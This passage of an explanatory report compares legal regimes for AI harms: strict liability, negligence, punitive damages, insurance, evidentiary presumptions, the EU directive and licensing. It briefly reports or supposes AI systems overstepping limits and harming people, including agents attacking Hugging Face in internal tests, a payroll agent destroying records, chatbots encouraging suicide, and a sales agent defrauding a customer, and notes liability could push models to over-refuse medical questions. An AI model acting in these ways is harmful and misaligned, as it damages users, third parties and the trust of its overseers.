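The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's attorney general relies on the same law in his suit against OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include using AI systems to improve AI systems and developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

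The nonprofits will probably find it hard to show that these practices are unlawful, because legislators have regulated advanced AI without plainly forbidding anyone to build it. A judge may also hesitate to weigh the benefits and dangers of a whole industry, and an order against five companies wouldn't stop their rivals abroad. The nonprofits' best evidence comes from the companies themselves, because a defendant can't easily call a danger speculative after warning of it. The nonprofits cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

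On November 13, the day after the nonprofits filed the suit, Bot Mutiny reported that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond once they receive the papers, so a decision on whether the case can proceed may take months.

### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would address both residual harm and activity level. The payroll company would pay for the $500,000 loss even though it had been careful, so it would stop running the agent when the harm outweighed the benefit.

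American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put others at great risk however carefully they are done. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand or a blasting crew's rubble hits you, the neighbour or crew owes you compensation even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil, who gives these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar comparison with dynamite, which builders need for tunnels even though they can't guarantee where the debris will land.

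Some proposals cover only the worst harms. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill that would make the most advanced developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. The bill would not help the furniture maker, because it applies only to catastrophic harm.

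Strict liability would also spare claimants from having to identify the missing precaution. Under negligence, a claimant who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must also prove that the test would have prevented her injury. Weil argues that this will often be impossible with AI models because nobody can trace what happened inside them.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that a strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose that each clean-up in the table also gives other people $5 of benefit that the company can't charge for, perhaps because tax officials receive tidier records. Three clean-ups would then be best, but a strictly liable company would still stop at two, and a company liable only for carelessness would still run four. Strict liability does slightly better on these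 figures. But if the benefit to others were $9 per clean-up, four would be best, and a negligence rule would lead the company to that number.

Ramakrishnan thinks these uncaptured benefits are especially large for general-purpose models. He imagines a model that teaches programming well, and a beginner who uses what he learned to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would have to pay under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, but Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result. He also considers a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm himself, it would train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

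One answer from defenders of strict liability is that a business which can't pay for the damage it does shouldn't exist, as an English judge said of a dangerous machine in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan replies that the rule would also affect what surviving companies offer. For example, a developer might sell to businesses instead of the public because some members of the public have mental illnesses and may come to harm. He adds that liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

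The second answer, which both Shavell and Weil give, is for the government to subsidise activities with wide benefits and still make companies pay for all the harm. In theory, companies would then weigh both the benefits and the harms correctly. But a general subsidy wouldn't help with the medicine question, because the developer would keep the subsidy and still train the model to refuse. The government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could design such a scheme or any agency run it.

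His argument is strong for medical advice and for models that developers give away. It is weaker for a payroll agent, because customers pay for most of the benefit it provides. The seller can add the expected cost of accidents to the price, and customers can decide whether the agent is still worth buying.

A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new germs. Courts would resist even this, according to Ramakrishnan, because they have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Under the latest Restatement, an activity in common use can't qualify as abnormally dangerous, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common. A legislature could ignore both obstacles but would still have to decide which capabilities the rule covers. An agent that attacks a power grid by itself seems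 abnormally dangerous. A model that finds flaws in code is a less clear case, whether the code is sophisticated or simple. Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to decide is to weigh risks against reasons for release, as courts already do in negligence cases.

He argues against the other alternatives partly because they leave out some harms. Product liability normally covers only products that someone sells or distributes. OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so product liability probably wouldn't apply. Nor would it apply if thieves stole a model from a developer that had stored it carelessly. Negligence covers both cases. He also worries that product liability would focus jurors on the finished product and its consumers, when the fault may lie in a company's procedures and the victim may be a stranger. He is still open to supplementing negligence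 with product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product. He objects to vicarious liability because there is no clear baseline for judging an agent.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that judges often relax the rules on causation when the defendant was plainly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew had last seen him more than five hours before they noticed he was missing. The captain didn't turn back. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court made the defendant pay in full. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was careless because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. Rulings like these could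 help the furniture maker if its lawyer can't prove that an alert employee would have stopped the deletion.

Strict liability wouldn't remove every question about cause, since the victim of a cyberattack would still have to show which model the attacker used. Under negligence, strong evidence of carelessness gives the judge a reason to be lenient if that proof is incomplete. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability judges would either consider the carelessness without admitting it or dismiss more claims.

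These arguments are mostly about how to make developers behave well, and they don't provide compensation for victims of residual harm. He accepts that some injured people will go uncompensated so that others can have useful technology. The furniture maker might reasonably object to paying for that.

### Losses too large to pay

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan has argued that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, and he applies the point to how a developer releases a model. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion under the first and $5 trillion under the second, which is also more profitable. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it might as well choose the second.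 Under negligence, choosing the first improves its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. The developer's lawyers can also tell its managers that following best practice offers some protection, which wouldn't be true under strict liability.

He concedes that the problem remains severe under either rule, and that the prospect of a ruinous judgment can make it worse. A developer that has already caused a disaster may have months or years before it must pay. If it expects to go bankrupt, it has little to lose by rushing into something riskier that might earn enough to save it.

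Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of larger accidents when smaller ones occur. The AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes his plan to let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of one of his talks, adds that courts would use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to cover uninsurable risks.

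Suppose a flaw in a type of agent creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster that nobody could pay for. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. The same flaw creates a 1 in 10 chance each year of a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's expected costs rise by $1 billion a year, which equals the expected loss from the disaster. The developer then has a reason to fix the flaw before either happens.

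American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but this plan would also apply them to careful developers. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation, and here they are a hundred times as large. A legislature could change the first rule but not the second. The court would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about such figures. If it estimated 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would fall from $10 billion to $100 million. The plan also wouldn't work if the disaster came before any smaller accident, because courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the damages.

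Compulsory insurance is a more ordinary remedy. Drivers must carry it so that their victims can collect, and a similar rule for deployers would help the customers of a small payroll company that couldn't pay $500,000. Weil's framework, as summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the agent's permissions and backups before it sells a policy.

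There may not be enough insurance available to cover a catastrophe. The nonprofits' complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic, shortly before it sold shares to the public, warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. America's nuclear industry has a partial solution in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Kierans and colleagues explain limits the industry's liability for a radiation accident to the maximum insurance available to it. The limit helps victims collect quickly, but Kierans and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the harm from an accident. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the limit. Compulsory insurance is therefore much better suited to smaller losses, such as deleted records or a kitchen fire, than to a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

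### When the claimant can't identify the mistake

Some victims have a good claim but can't prove it, because the company holds the records and few outsiders understand how its model works. Ramakrishnan points out that even an expert witness may be hard to find, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, still have friends there or own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

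He proposes that courts let a model's behaviour count as evidence that its developer was careless. If a model malfunctions in an obvious way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could take her case to a jury without showing what the developer did wrong. The jury could infer that the developer had been careless, though it wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

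The idea comes from an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, she doesn't have to explain how it fell, because barrels rarely fall from windows unless someone was careless. To identify the equivalent of the falling barrel for a model, Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could ask either whether the model's behaviour would have been a serious wrong, such as a crime, if a person had done it, or whether the model violated a clear expectation of safety.

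The choice of test matters for agents. An agent that breaks into another company's computers fails the first test, but a payroll agent that deletes the wrong records passes it, because a clerk could make the same mistake. The furniture maker would therefore need the second test, and could argue that nobody expects software for removing duplicates to destroy seven years of unique records.

One objection is that claimants who can win by pointing to a malfunction have less reason to look for evidence of negligence. Lawsuits over negligence sometimes reveal dangerous conduct that the public and regulators didn't know about. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person with a strong claim bear the burden of informing the public. He also thinks most claimants would look anyway, because proof of outrageous conduct brings larger damages. In the first lawsuits that blamed OpenAI's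 chatbot for suicides, for instance, families have alleged that the company cut its safety testing short to release a model sooner.

The malfunction doctrine doesn't help a claimant who has suffered a kind of loss that negligence law doesn't cover. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer's loss is purely economic and she will usually recover nothing. Ramakrishnan would therefore extend the developer's duty of care to cover conduct by an agent that would be fraud, or another intentional wrong or crime, if a person did it. Courts have taken smaller steps in this direction. New York's highest court let a victim of a banker's fraud sue the bank for careless supervision, because the bank knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud.

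Htin's rebuttable presumption, described earlier, would apply more widely, because any harm that nobody could explain would trigger it. Even developers can't fully explain most of what a large neural network does, so the presumption might arise in nearly every case, and a company with good paperwork might nearly always rebut it. A court could avoid this by also asking for evidence that the precautions worked.

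The European Union has already written a presumption into law. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable whether or not it was careless. Htin describes a rule under which a court must presume that the system caused the harm if its complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove. The claimant must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

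| Rule | What the claimant must show | What the court presumes | How the defendant can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine | The model behaved in a clearly flawed way | The jury may infer carelessness | Evidence that it took reasonable care |
| Htin's presumption | The system caused harm that nobody can explain | Carelessness | Records showing that it followed a recognised standard |
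| The EU directive | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Evidence that the product was sound or didn't cause the harm |

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after December 9. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally. A family might recover for photographs an agent deleted, but a European furniture maker could not recover for lost pay records. Victims would also still bear some residual harm, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a manufacturer usually has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

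The EU had planned a second law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI system did.

### The incentive not to look

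Liability can discourage a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. If a test reveals a danger, the results may later help a claimant prove that the model caused her injury. They may also show that the developer knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. A thorough investigation can be evidence of care, but Ramakrishnan thinks developers' fear of creating evidence against themselves will often outweigh this benefit.

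The law on causation can also affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model on the developer's own servers, the developer may have logs showing that an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. The law therefore gives the developer a reason to publish the model, even though publishing it can be more dangerous.

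Makers of toxic chemicals have faced similar incentives, but Ramakrishnan considers AI more worrying for two reasons. Regulators can force chemical and car makers to test their products or report dangers, but AI developers face nothing comparable. Also, most of the expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies that build it, so the public depends on them to discover the risks.

Strict liability wouldn't solve this. Victims would no longer need evidence of carelessness to win compensation, but they would still want that evidence to seek punitive damages. Evidence that the model caused harm would become even more damaging to the company, because the company could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

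Haykel describes a possible remedy in which companies get immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. A company with immunity could publish its failures without helping anyone to sue it, but the people its agents harmed would lose their claims. Ramakrishnan instead suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that harm someone after failing to investigate and disclose the danger, or to hire independent auditors to look for it. After a catastrophe, the company's directors might have to pay personally. He also suggests penalising a developer that omitted a safety precaution a comparable developer had used. One careful company would then have more influence over its rivals than the single tug company with radios had in *The T.J. Hooper*.

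Like other liability, these penalties apply only after someone has been hurt and has won a lawsuit. A developer that expects its failures to stay secret, or expects to be bankrupt if they come out, may still prefer not to look for them.

### Licensing and inspection before deployment

For these reasons Ramakrishnan concludes that liability by itself is inadequate for the most advanced AI and "in certain respects perverse". He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and to give government officials or independent private experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is harmed. This is a change from September 2024, when he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing.

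Regulators can also combine licensing with liability. Under an older proposal by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, an agency would certify AI systems as safe, and strict liability would generally apply to uncertified systems. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and they cite the Price-Anderson Act as evidence that limiting liability can persuade companies to volunteer.

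One objection to regulating AI is that a regulator would have no agreed test to apply, just as the first federal steamboat inspectors had none. An agency that licensed models now might approve dangerous ones and give their developers a certificate to show a jury. Ramakrishnan's answer is that regulators should first learn more about the risks, and he and Dean Ball have argued that reducing this uncertainty may be the main task of regulation for now. At a minimum, developers would have to disclose how they test and monitor their riskiest work. Stricter regulation could resemble the close government supervision of nuclear power. Congress followed a similar order with steamboat boilers, but hundreds of people died while it was still gathering information.

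Weil still thinks AI governance should rest mainly on liability. The disagreement matters most for catastrophes, after which a lawsuit is of little use. Licensing can't replace liability for everyday losses, because a licensed agent will still occasionally delete the wrong file. Inspectors could examine the few most advanced models before release, but they couldn't visit every small firm that connects one to its customers' records. The furniture maker would still need a negligence claim, a better contract or its own insurance.
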